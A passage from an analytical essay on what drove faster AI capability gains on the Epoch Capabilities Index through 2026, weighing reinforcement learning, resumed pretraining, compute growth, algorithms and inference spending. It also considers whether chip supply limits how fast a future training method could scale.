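xAI, which claimed the highest ratio, gained the least, and DeepSeek gained the most. But DeepSeek also had the most catching up to do, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. If the table ended three weeks later, it would include Astra and OpenAI's rise would be 17 points. Anthropic gained 18 points over the year and has never published an RL ratio. The comparison is consistent with an overhang but gives it little support.

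Google's record models are evidence that RL wasn't the only way to stay ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro briefly held the ECI record in spring 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro regained it for Google in November with a score of 153.1. SemiAnalysis thought Google's post-training for Gemini 3 was still small next to that of its competitors, and that Google had gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. This is an outside estimate, and RL compute equal to a small share of a very large pretraining run can still be a lot.

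Pretraining also recovered at OpenAI. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the company had fixed the problems that had kept it on GPT-4o's base model. In November OpenAI published a history of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the history showed improvement over time, and OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure of the pace of AI development. A better base model usually gains more from the same RL, so resumed pretraining could have made up for slower growth in RL compute. This explanation has the best evidence for 2026, although no one has published how many ECI points resumed pretraining added.

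Growth in total compute explains less, because steady growth can sustain progress but can't explain why it became faster. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same for 2026. The compute used in training runs had already been growing at about that rate before reasoning models.

Better algorithms could explain the acceleration, because they let a company get more from the same chips. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model from March 2026, scored 149.3, almost as much as GPT-5 had seven months earlier. Small models can learn from the output of large ones, so this doesn't prove that training at the frontier became equally efficient. AI may also now be speeding up the research. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast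 as it would without AI, and possibly three times as fast. That could have contributed to the latest scores, but it can't explain the acceleration of 2024, which, as Popst points out, began at least 18 months before coding models were much help to researchers.

The newest models also use far more compute to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, almost four times the median, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. Some of the model's lead on the ECI may therefore come from longer thinking rather than training.

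OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend more compute on each answer, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's best score rose by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, compared with 12.2 points a year for the standard versions alone. Heavier use of inference thus accounts for about a quarter of OpenAI's apparent progress in that period, and possibly more, because the standard versions may also have been thinking longer.

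A single index can't separate these causes. It also hides how different skills developed, since a large gain in mathematics can offset a lack of progress in writing. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

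### What a later method could draw on

Future models might learn more from their own experience than today's models do through RL, for example by continuing to learn during months of real work. If RL already uses the whole training budget, a company that wants to add such a method has to take chips from its experiments or from serving customers, or rent them from other firms.

There is a good case that a new method could still scale up fast, because it could replace part of RL, just as RL took chips from pretraining. A method that starts with 1% of the training budget can grow almost a hundredfold without extra chips, as long as it is better than what it displaces. It could also draw on the compute used outside final training runs, which is much larger, since those runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

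The chips that serve customers could also become part of the reserve if a model learned from the work it does for them, because the same tokens would both serve customers and provide training data. The company would still have to judge the quality of the work and get permission to use it. Learning from a token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so the company could probably train on only part of the work.

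The opposing case is that nearly all of these chips are already in use, and that diverting them has become more expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% that year. A company that moves chips away from customers now loses more revenue than it would have in 2024. Research chips are no easier to spare, because a new method needs the most experiments at the beginning, when nobody knows which tasks and settings work. Taking chips from those experiments would slow the work needed to scale the method.

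OpenAI and Anthropic can grow by taking over chips that other firms use, but the room to do so shrinks as their share rises. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At 20%, they could grow fivefold by taking over the rest. In Epoch AI's example, their share reaches 80% after about five years, and taking over the rest would then let them grow only 1.25-fold. After that they can grow only as fast as the world builds data centres. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

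Building faster would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies have absorbed the remaining chips, fourfold yearly growth would require spending to more than double every year. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

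A new method could therefore probably scale up quickly by taking compute from RL, but a comparable increase in total training compute looks much harder than in 2024. OpenAI got its steepest rise on the ECI from a method that used only a small part of its chips. If the next method works the same way, a shortage of chips won't prevent its first large gain but will slow later ones.
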